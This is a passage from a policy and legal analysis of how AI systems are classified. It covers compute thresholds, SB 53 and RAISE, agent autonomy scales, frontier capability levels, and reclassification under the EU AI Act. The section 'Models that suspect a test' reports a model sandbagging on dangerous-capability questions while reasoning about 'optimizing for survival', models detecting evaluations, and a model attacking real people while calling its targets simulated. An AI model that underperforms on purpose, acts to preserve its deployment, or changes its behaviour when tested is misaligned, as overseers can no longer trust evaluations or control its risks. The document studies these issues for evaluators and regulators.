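Whether the threshold selects the right models depends on how well compute tracks capability. In *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, Heim (2024) defended training compute as a way to identify models that deserve oversight. A regulator can know a model's training compute before release, and a developer can't easily reduce it without weakening the model, at least when methods stay the same.

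Heim was more cautious in a 2025 study with Erben and others. In its data on 231 language models, larger training runs clearly led to better prediction of the next word. But after further training, compute was only weakly correlated with average performance across many tasks, and it did not reliably predict performance on individual ones. They found that the link between pre-training compute and capabilities has weakened, partly because developers now get more from later training and from reasoning while the model is in use. For DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, for example, about 20% of the compute went to training after pre-training.

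Ansari (2026) goes further, calling the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". Ansari bases this conclusion on other researchers' work, not new measurements, and still considers thresholds useful for initial screening. The evidence supports that limited role. A model trained with 10^26 operations will usually be more capable than a contemporary one trained with 10^24, but there is little reason to expect much difference between models trained with 9 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25.

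Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Such performance could come from hidden training or a real breakthrough, so it does not prove that the report was false.

### Revenue tests in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its compute threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The developer of such a model must publish certain information when releasing it and report critical safety incidents. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework and assessing catastrophic risks from internal use, apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

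The EU and California also count training compute differently. California includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but its definition does not mention synthetic data. A developer therefore cannot assume that the total it reports in the EU is also correct under California's rules.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. It also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the law in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to California's. The amended law uses a $500 million revenue test and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Older summaries still describe the spending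 test, so the amended text is the one to use when applying the law.

Revenue is easy to check because companies already keep accounts, and a revenue test spares small developers the cost of the heaviest duties. But revenue measures the developer's size, and a model is no less dangerous because its developer has few customers. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations on the chips in the earlier example would cost about $140 million. A well-funded laboratory with no products could afford that and still avoid California's heaviest duties, though New York's spending test would have covered it.

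The revenue test also has a delay. A company that earns $450 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 does not become "large" until 2028, even if it trains its most powerful model in early 2027. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a large company cannot keep a laboratory's revenue separate by putting the laboratory in a subsidiary. It has a better chance if it supplies money and chips to a laboratory it does not control. A reviewer should check who appoints the directors and who can veto major decisions, as well as who owns the shares.

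### The review of the 10^25 threshold

The EU threshold has stayed the same while training runs have grown. Erben and colleagues report that compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to cross 10^25 in the coming months. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. If the unit had to examine each of those models thoroughly, it would have roughly one person per model.

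Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, so that it captures the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Llama 3.1 405B would then fall below the threshold. They also acknowledge the argument that a regulator that wants to cover a fixed level of capability would have to lower the threshold, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute as algorithms improve.

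Whether a threshold should stay fixed or rise over time depends on what the class is for. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours a threshold that rises with them. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon keeps that ability when a better model appears. Erben and colleagues point out that society may have better defences by then, though this would need evidence for each risk.

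Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art (ai-act-law.eu). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year and lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk. In May 2026, the Commission stated on its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page that the threshold was "currently under review". Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

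Ansari still listed 10^25 as in force in September, and the Commission appears not to have announced an outcome by early December 2026. Until it does, a provider that expects to exceed 10^25 has to notify the Commission, even if its model would fall below a future threshold of 10^26.

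## Autonomy levels for agents and capability levels for frontier models

Two models trained with the same compute can differ in ability, and a company can turn either into a chatbot or into an agent that works alone for hours. Some newer schemes therefore classify AI by what it does or could do. Autonomy levels sort agents by how much they do without involving a person. Capability levels sort frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, by how much they could contribute to serious harm. The AI Act doesn't base its classes on either kind of level. Autonomy levels appear mostly in official guidance and companies' internal policies, but California law and an EU code of practice now hold developers to the capability levels they set for themselves.

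### Scales of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels, each named after the role that remains for the user:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request while the user plans and decides |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the user, who can take over at any time |
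| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks the user for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs consent for an important action |
| 5 | Observer | Works without any input from the user, who can only read the logs or switch it off |

As with SAE's driving levels, autonomy on this scale is a design choice, so a very capable agent is at a low level if it must ask before every action. The scale also doesn't measure how much an agent's tools allow it to do. A rule based on autonomy alone would put an agent that does sums all day without supervision in a stricter class than one that asks before each payment it makes from a company's bank account. Yet the first agent can do little damage if its only tool is a calculator, while a single careless approval of a payment could be expensive.

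The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, written for federal departments, illustrates four levels of autonomy with the task of arranging a meeting. At Level 1 the software suggests times, and at Level 2 it drafts an invitation for approval. At Level 3 it schedules the meeting from a general instruction and then notifies the user. At Level 4 it also monitors people's availability and can reschedule within set limits.

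These scales do not match. A Level 3 agent under the first scheme asks for the user's preferences as it works, but one under the Canadian scheme sends the invitations and reports afterwards. The schemes also use the same names differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, includes an older scale on which the AI is a "consultant" at Level 2 and a "collaborator" at Level 3. Feng and colleagues instead call the user a "collaborator" at Level 2 and a "consultant" at Level 3. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) has a scale for software development that runs from 0 to 4. If a contract forbids agents "above Level 3" without naming a scale, the buyer and the vendor can disagree in good faith about what it allows.

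An agent's level affects a company's costs once duties depend on it. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which companies can use to sort the agents they build for themselves, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. A team that wants to launch quickly therefore has a reason to describe its agent as Level 3. Singapore's IMDA deals with an agent's settings more directly. According to FutureCIO, its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy, tools and data, and to define when a person must approve an action.

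### One coding agent in three configurations

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shows how easily an agent's autonomy level can change. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the agent runs commands by default in a sandbox, an isolated environment without network access, and can edit only files in the current project. Users can approve commands to run outside the sandbox and can allow access to some or all websites. Another option bypasses both the approvals and the sandbox.

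Suppose a software company uses an agent like this to fix bugs:

| Configuration | Level on the five-level scale | Canadian level | What a wrong command could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the code and suggests changes, which a developer makes by hand | 1 | 1 | Nothing, unless the developer accepts a bad suggestion |
| It edits files and runs tests in the sandbox, and asks before doing anything outside it | 4 | 3 inside the sandbox, 2 outside it | Damage the project's files, which the team can usually restore |
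| It works overnight with no approvals or sandbox, and has the password to the customer database | 5 | 3, or 4 if it also watches for new faults and starts work by itself | Delete or publish customers' data |

The model and the vendor are the same in every row, and the company can move from the second row to the third by changing a few settings. A vendor can therefore state a level only for a particular configuration, not for the product as a whole. OpenAI similarly warns customers approved to use its models for security work that this approval does not set up their tools, environment or permitted scope.

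The second row is debatable. Codex lets a developer redirect the agent while it works, which sounds more like Level 2 or 3. But if the developer starts the task and leaves, the agent contacts them only when it needs permission. So the level depends on the developer's habits as well as the software.

Approvals can also become a formality, as they do with nominal reviewers of hiring tools. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of Level 4. The vendor can truthfully call the product a Level 4 agent, although it works much like a Level 5 agent. If the vendor added the approval requests only to get the lower level, that is category arbitrage, and the approval log will probably show hundreds of decisions, each made within a second or two.

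Other software can change an agent's autonomy level without anyone modifying the agent. A Government of Canada guide gives the example of a department's customer-service agent that should only draft replies. Certain actions in the department's ticketing system automatically mark a case as resolved, so the agent starts closing cases before clients have received full service. The guide recommends reassessing the risks whenever an agent's tools, data, permissions or scope change.

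The five-level scale can fail for a chain of agents because its definition of a "user" includes other AI agents. Three agents could each be rated Level 2 because they collaborate closely with one another, yet the group might need no human. Anyone applying the scale should count only human users and treat linked agents as one system, as the Commission's draft guidelines do for high-risk uses.

### Certifying an agent's level

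Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence about its behaviour, and the certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. Giving the agent a new tool for editing databases, for instance, would invalidate the certificate. This deals with the instability, but a company that changes its agents' tools every week would need constant renewals, even with the proposed faster procedure for minor updates.

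The proposed test is less convincing. The evaluator first gives the agent a set of tasks with no human help. If it reaches the required score, it is at Level 5. Otherwise the evaluator repeats the tasks with approvals, then with advice, and keeps adding help until the agent succeeds. This mixes autonomy with ability, so an unreliable agent would get a low level because it needs help, even if its owner runs it unsupervised, which is arguably the most dangerous arrangement. A developer could also lower an agent's level by making it stop for pointless confirmations, since it could then no longer finish alone. An inspector would learn more from the agent's permissions and logs as a customer runs it.

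### Capability levels and who sets them

Developers of frontier models define their own capability levels. In a safety framework, a company describes dangerous abilities, sets thresholds for them, and commits to stronger safeguards for models that reach a threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has levels called High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is High in AI self-improvement if it matches a good mid-career research engineer.

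Such definitions leave a lot to judgement. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template from a research organisation that evaluates AI models, contains a more measurable threshold. A model reaches the framework's cyber tier if it can succeed half the time on challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours, though somebody still has to choose the challenges.

The company also decides whether a model has reached a capability level. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group and the company's leaders review the test results. Their decision determines which of the company's promises apply, but it does not affect the model's class under the AI Act. A developer that assigns a low level saves the cost of safeguards and can often release the model sooner.

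California's SB 53 makes these promises legally binding on the large developers it covers. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), these developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish and must not make misleading statements about their compliance. Penalties can run into millions of dollars.

In the EU, providers of systemic-risk models can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they meet the Act's duties. Signatories must adopt a safety framework and report on their models to the Commission's AI Office. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the framework must also describe who is responsible for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. If a model turns out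 to be at the wrong level, the AI Office should at least be able to find out who was responsible for the classification.

Neither California nor the EU defines the levels. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe the tiers or safeguards in its template, and that developers are free to choose others. This gives companies a reason to be vague, because it is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to apply a particular safeguard to every model at a certain level than a promise to take "appropriate measures".

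### Anthropic's precautionary upgrade of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses AI Safety Levels (ASL). *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that Claude Opus 4 would be the first model released under ASL-3. Anthropic had released all its earlier models under ASL-2. ASL-3 aims to stop people from using a model to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to prevent theft of the model's weights.

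Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need ASL-3 protections. It had ruled out that need for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but could not yet do so for Opus 4. Under the policy, a model needs the higher protections if it reaches a threshold or if Anthropic has not yet determined that it is sufficiently far below one. The company called the upgrade proactive, but on a plain reading of that rule it had little choice unless it could show that Opus 4 was well short of the threshold.

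For the upgrade, Anthropic added classifiers that check requests and answers in real time for weapons-related content. These require some extra computation and block some legitimate questions. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

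A provisional level can still cause confusion. The forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused Anthropic of changing an earlier commitment. In the discussion, a reader asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic only treats as if it had, and whether this difference meant that Anthropic had not technically broken its commitment. A framework can avoid this confusion by stating that every promise attached to a level also applies to models placed there as a precaution.

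### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. This was also a precaution, as OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. But the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests, so OpenAI could not rule it out. OpenAI added monitoring and identity checks for some users, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company delayed full access for developers who might automate the model at scale.

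The dispute concerns a different set of safeguards, meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the framework required these safeguards for a model at the High level, and that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked.

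OpenAI conceded that its framework was ambiguous on this point. It explained its intended meaning in a note in the system card published with the model, and promised clearer wording in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, Nolan reported.

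Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, its conclusion depends on the claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and the judgement of internal experts. The evidence in the card is mixed. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that the model solved no challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage cyber scenarios. But OpenAI's own cyber tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and American government testers saw the model make progress on hard tasks after tens of hours of work.

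OpenAI thus treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It could not rule out High cyber capability, so it applied the stricter level. It could not measure long-range autonomy well either, but there it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the extra safeguards. Anthropic's rule for Opus 4 would have favored applying them, because it requires the company to show that a model is well below a threshold. OpenAI's approach can be defended, since a company that took precautions against every ability it cannot measure would rarely release anything. But a framework should specify in advance, for each level, whether uncertainty triggers the safeguards. A company that decides this on the day of release will be under pressure to choose the reading that lets the release go ahead.

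Companies can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. An update may correct a threshold that nobody could measure, or exempt a model that was about to cross the old one. A reviewer can compare the date of the change with the latest test results of the models then in development.

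### Selective benchmarks and scoring rules

A company can influence a model's level through its choice of tests. OpenAI requires a model to do well on all three of its cyber tests before considering it for the High level, and earlier models stayed below that level because they fell short on at least one. When a model must pass every test, each added test makes the level harder to reach. If a model has an 80% chance of passing each test, and the results are independent, it will pass all of them 51% of the time when there are three tests and 26% of the time when there are six.

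Small differences in test scores can also affect a model's classification. OpenAI concluded that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was not consistent enough for High. On the benchmark that OpenAI associates with consistency, the old model scored 87% and the new one 90%. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges, because of technical problems with the rest, and made three attempts at each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102. The higher level did not depend on those three attempts alone, because the new model also passed 80% of the scenarios in a test of complete attacks in a simulated network, compared with 53% for the old one. But a company that wanted to delay the higher classification could have called the consistency results equal.

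Scoring rules have a similar effect. In the simulated network, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. A model with a 10% chance of success per trial would pass 81% of the time, compared with 10% if it had a single trial. The 16-trial rule makes sense for cyberattacks, since an attacker can usually try again.

A reviewer should ask for the results of every test the company ran, and for the date when it chose the tests and the pass marks. The card for GPT-5.3-Codex includes results that support different conclusions, which makes selective reporting easier to rule out. For example, the model succeeded 86% of the time in Irregular's simulated network attacks, compared with 100% for the older GPT-5.2-Thinking. A company that published only that comparison could have presented its new model as less capable than the old one.

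### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through good instructions, suitable tools, enough time and repeated attempts. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it will be for a determined user. According to techUK, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has found that scaffolding remains a key factor in what AI can do. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools and plan its work.

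One of OpenAI's cyber scenarios shows that a little help can change a test result. The model had to find a flaw in a program and use it to break into a server. Earlier models succeeded only when the testers supplied certain memory addresses, while GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without them. A tester who did not supply the addresses would have recorded a failure for the earlier models, even though an attacker with some expertise could have supplied them.

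To avoid this problem, Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns per challenge, chose a very high reasoning setting, and restarted the agent when it gave up or asked for hints. An overworked team that uses the default settings and stops the first time the agent gives up will unintentionally get lower scores.

Refusals can also make a model seem less capable than it is. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions about dangerous biology and answers 42 of the other 70 correctly. Its score is 42%, but it got 60% of the questions it answered right, and a user who gets around the refusals may see about the same rate. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, which would give this model 72%. That may be too high, but the error would push the model towards the stricter level. Another solution, from METR's template, is to give outside evaluators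 a version of the model with minimal safety measures.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may also deliberately score below its ability on a sound test, which researchers call "sandbagging". Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions in areas such as biology or chemistry, even when nothing in its instructions gave it a reason to. In some cases its written reasoning included discussion of "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment. If sandbagging affected enough answers, the model would get a lower capability level even though its developer had tested it honestly.

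Sandbagging is most likely to matter if a model can tell a test from ordinary use. In December 2026, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and a technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models indicate that many of the properties that let people detect undesirable behaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

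A model can think about being tested without behaving differently because of it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses automated audits of Mythos 5.2's behaviour in which Anthropic examined the model's internal workings. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic reported little about the size or direction of the effect. The audits also concern behaviour, so they cannot show how many points a model loses on a test of its abilities.

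During an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, the model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in recreations of the test, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. The paper advises evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

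A reassuring test result deserves less weight if the model's reasoning mentions that it may be in an evaluation. Failing a weapons test, for example, is then only weak evidence that the model belongs at the lighter level. The evaluator can rewrite the tasks to look like ordinary customer requests and, if the score rises, use the higher score to set the level.

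## When a system or a company changes class after release

Even a correct classification covers only one version of a model, and the developer may release another the following month. After a system is classified under the EU AI Act, its provider may retrain it or add a feature, a customer may find a new use for it, a reseller may put its own name on it, or the Commission may change the list of high-risk uses. Any of these can change the system's class or the company responsible for it, so each is a reason to classify the system again.

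Companies can easily overlook that changing a system after release can make it high-risk. The AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help service, tells them that a system's evolution has no legal implications "in principle", but makes an exception for high-risk systems. A company whose system is not yet high-risk could conclude from this that changing it has no legal implications.

### Three ways to become the provider

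The provider of a high-risk system must assess it before sale, document it, register it and monitor it afterwards. A deployer mainly has to follow the instructions, oversee the system and keep its logs. According to the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer, reseller or other third party becomes the provider in three cases.

A company can become the provider of a high-risk system by rebranding it. For example, a payroll company that buys a high-risk CV-ranking tool and sells it under its own name becomes the tool's provider, even if it doesn't change the code. The payroll company and the developer can allocate the duties differently by contract, an option that Article 25(1) mentions only for rebranding. A company also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk.

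In the remaining case, a new purpose makes a system high-risk. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist. The company has become the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the chat system's purpose, even though it did not alter the system itself.

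Honest mistakes are more likely when nobody decides on the new use. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant. Some personnel staff use it to summarise CVs, and others use it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this makes the company a provider, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers. The case for treating the company as a provider would be much stronger if it had put the prompt for comparing candidates in its hiring manual. An AI agent might also start comparing candidates on its own during a broader task. Article 25 is poorly suited to that situation because it is written for cases where somebody modified the purpose.

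The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 to explain all three cases in more detail, but appears not to have published them by early December 2026. In its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the Commission only restates the cases and tells third parties to be mindful of them.

### What the first provider still owes

Once a third party becomes the provider, the original provider no longer has that role for that specific system, but it must still help the new provider. Under the July 2026 amendment, this help includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

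A vendor can save a great deal by excluding high-risk uses. Yew and colleagues compare this to how Microsoft deflected its duty under data protection law to inform students about their data, by arguing that the school was responsible.

Suppose a vendor sells an assistant to 200 lenders and forbids its use in credit decisions, but 30 of them use it for that anyway. Each of the 30 has to assess the same software, and this rule gives them no right to the vendor's documentation. If the vendor had declared the use, it could have done most of that work once. A vendor that knows about the 30 lenders and keeps the exclusion only to avoid the duties is engaged in category arbitrage.

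Many exclusions are legitimate, since a company that sells a parcel-tracking chatbot shouldn't have to support loan decisions. The vendor also may not know how its customers use the chatbot. Schnurr notes that the Act does not seem to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider, and that a vendor with many customers may be unable to monitor them all. A reviewer can check support requests and sales records for evidence that the vendor knew, especially if its engineers helped a lender set up the excluded use.

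Two other rules may limit what the vendor gains. If its marketing invalidates the exclusion under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, the vendor has been the provider of a high-risk system from the beginning. Article 25(4) also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs. Commercial suppliers cannot opt out of this duty, but Schnurr considers it unclear whether the duty still applies to a vendor that has excluded high-risk uses. If it does, the vendor gains much less from the exclusion.

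### When an update is a substantial modification

The AI Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The modified system needs a new conformity assessment, even if the original provider made the change.

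Schnurr applies this to a retailer that buys a high-risk tool assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. He thinks the first change below is likely to be substantial and leaves the others open. The answers given here for the others follow from the definition.

| Change | Is it substantial? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also ranks employees for promotion, using performance and attendance data, and adds analysis of applicants' videos | Likely, unless the original assessment covered this |
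| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies | Probably, if the assessment was limited to entry-level jobs |
| The retailer retrains the tool on the last twelve months of applications | Usually not, but it could be if the retraining was unplanned and makes results worse for some groups |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights in the vendor's settings menu | Probably not, if the vendor assessed the full range of settings |
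| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | It depends on whether the assessment planned for a replacement and its effects |

A planned change is not substantial, so providers have an incentive to include as many changes as possible in the plan. A provider might write that it "may retrain or replace the model at any time" and treat every later update as foreseen. For systems that continue to learn after release, *Update Opacity* (2026) explains that the provider must determine, assess and document the changes in advance. A reviewer should look for limits in the plan that can be tested, such as a rule that permits retraining only while the selection rates of men and women stay within three percentage points of each other.

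Small updates can also add up. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) imagines a hospital triage system that its provider retrains overnight for about a month after a disease outbreak. The provider also adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment.

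Ferrario would treat the changed system as the same one only if its function, its commitments on matters such as fairness and explanation, and its overall level of performance against them were unchanged. This test would detect the new explanations, which an accuracy figure would not reflect. But the overall level combines many requirements into one number, so a gain in accuracy could hide a loss in fairness.

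Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider periodic checks on whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, but wants it to weigh the extra burden. He wrote the paper for CERRE, whose members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the project, and he generally favours leaving routine updates alone. The check need not add much work, because providers must already monitor high-risk systems. They would have to compare each version with the one they originally assessed, not just with the previous one. Ten updates that each raise the rate of wrongful rejections by half a percentage point would look minor individually but raise it by five points in total.

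Even this comparison can miss a change that starts in another system. In Schnurr's hospital example, one vendor recalibrates a tool that scores patients' surgical risk. Another vendor's alarm system sets its thresholds from those scores, so it may become less reliable even though nobody has modified it.

### Prompts instead of retraining

Yew and colleagues expect some deployers to adjust a system through prompts instead of retraining it, so that they can deny having substantially modified it. The definition of substantial modification gives this argument little support, because it depends on a change's effect and not on the technique. If an employer instructs a hiring tool to mark down career gaps, the tool may reject more parents, even though its weights have not changed. Schnurr includes revised system prompts among the changes that can affect compliance.

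The argument is stronger for general-purpose models, because the one-third rule measures modifications by training compute and a prompt uses none. But a company can be the provider of a system without being the provider of the model inside it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes some of the uncertainty about modifications to the lack of a clear definition of a model.

*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes how two companies handled this. One of them, the Swiss company Unique AI, sells a platform that banks and insurers use for tasks such as investment research. After obtaining a legal opinion, it classified itself in its usual set-up as a distributor, not a provider, partly because it adds prompts and document retrieval to other companies' products without altering the language model, and because it excludes high-risk uses. Leaving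 the model unaltered is a good reason not to count Unique AI as the model's provider, but it does not settle who provides the platform. If Unique AI developed the platform and supplies it under its own name, it looks like the provider of an AI system.

The other company sells chatbots based on GPT-4 under a new name. It accepted that it was a downstream provider but concluded that its system was not high-risk because it had excluded high-risk uses in its policy and restricted them technically. The technical restrictions make its position more convincing because a reviewer can test them.

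Changing a system's prompts often costs less than retraining the model, so choosing to do so is not evidence that a company is trying to avoid stricter rules. A reviewer should ask for the dated history of the system's prompts and run the same test cases on the versions before and after each major change.

### When the Commission changes the list

A system can also change class without anyone modifying it. The Commission must review Annex III every year. It can add uses, and it can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, but only if the removal does not lower the overall level of protection.

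Suppose the Commission added tenant screening to Annex III in 2029. A provider that had correctly treated its tenant-screening tool as unlisted would have to classify it again. The provider could easily miss the change, because its classification file was correct when written. A reviewer should compare the file's date with the date of the latest change to Annex III.

### The cut-off for existing systems

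Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, until their design changes significantly. The cut-off was originally 2 August 2026. In the preamble to its 2026 amendment, the European Union describes the exemption as covering systems placed on the market before the relevant rules apply. That moves the cut-off to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

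Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. The AI Act Service Desk gives 31 December 2030 in one of its answers, but the Commission's draft guidelines give that date only for components of certain large EU computer systems.

The exemption covers a whole "type and model", including copies not yet sold. If a provider lawfully sells one unit on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling identical units for years without meeting the high-risk duties. A company with a half-finished hiring tool therefore has a reason to sell it to one friendly customer before the deadline and then leave the design unchanged. There is no evidence yet on whether companies will do this, because the first cut-off is a year away.

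Commercial pressure will limit the practice. A hiring tool from 2027 may look outdated by 2029, buyers may insist on a compliant product, and the supplier of the underlying model may withdraw it. The Act's prohibitions, data protection law and discrimination law apply regardless of when a system was released.

The exemption also discourages improvements. A provider that discovers its tool rejects too many older applicants may need to redesign it, but a significant redesign would subject the tool to all the high-risk duties. Leaving the fault in place would be cheaper unless the provider were sued.

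Some exemption for older systems was reasonable, because providers could not have designed them to meet standards that did not yet exist. But this justifies extra time more than a permanent exemption. The Act sets a final deadline for public authorities' systems and gives general-purpose models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. It could also have set a deadline for private companies' older high-risk systems.

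It is also unclear what counts as a significant design change. The preamble to the 2024 Act treats the term as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, but that concept depends on an initial conformity assessment, which an exempt system may never have had. Providers that update online software every week will also struggle to identify a "unit" or an unchanged design. A reviewer should ask for a copy of the version on sale at the cut-off and compare it with the current one, since a provider can change a product without changing its name.

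### One chatbot from 2026 to 2029

Suppose a vendor builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's general-purpose model and supplies it to a private bank. All the vendor's documents limit the chatbot to questions about accounts and rule out using it to assess anyone for credit. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, uses a similar chatbot as an example of integrating a model without materially modifying it, so the model's developer keeps the duties for the model.

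| Date | Event | Class of the chatbot | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | The bank starts using the chatbot | No class-specific duties apply yet | Vendor, as provider |
| 2 August 2026 | The transparency rules start to apply | Transparency duties | Vendor, which must ensure that customers know they are talking to an AI |
| 2 December 2026 | The extra time for marking output ends | Transparency duties | Vendor, which must also mark generated text so that machines can detect it |
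| 2 December 2027 | The Annex III rules start to apply | Transparency duties only, because answering account questions is not a listed use | Vendor |
| 1 March 2028 | The bank connects the chatbot to customer records and instructs it to assess who qualifies for a loan | High-risk, with transparency duties as well | Bank, which is now both provider and deployer |
| 1 September 2028 | The bank adds spending data that its conformity assessment did not cover, which changes the results for some groups | High-risk, and the bank needs a new assessment | Bank |
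| 1 March 2029 | A furniture chain offers the chatbot under its own name to customers who want a loan | High-risk | Furniture chain, unless its contract leaves the duties with the bank |

In August, Fadilpašić (2026) warned small businesses in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* that the chatbot rules had taken effect even though the high-risk rules were on hold. A bank that had heard only about the delay could have missed the second row.

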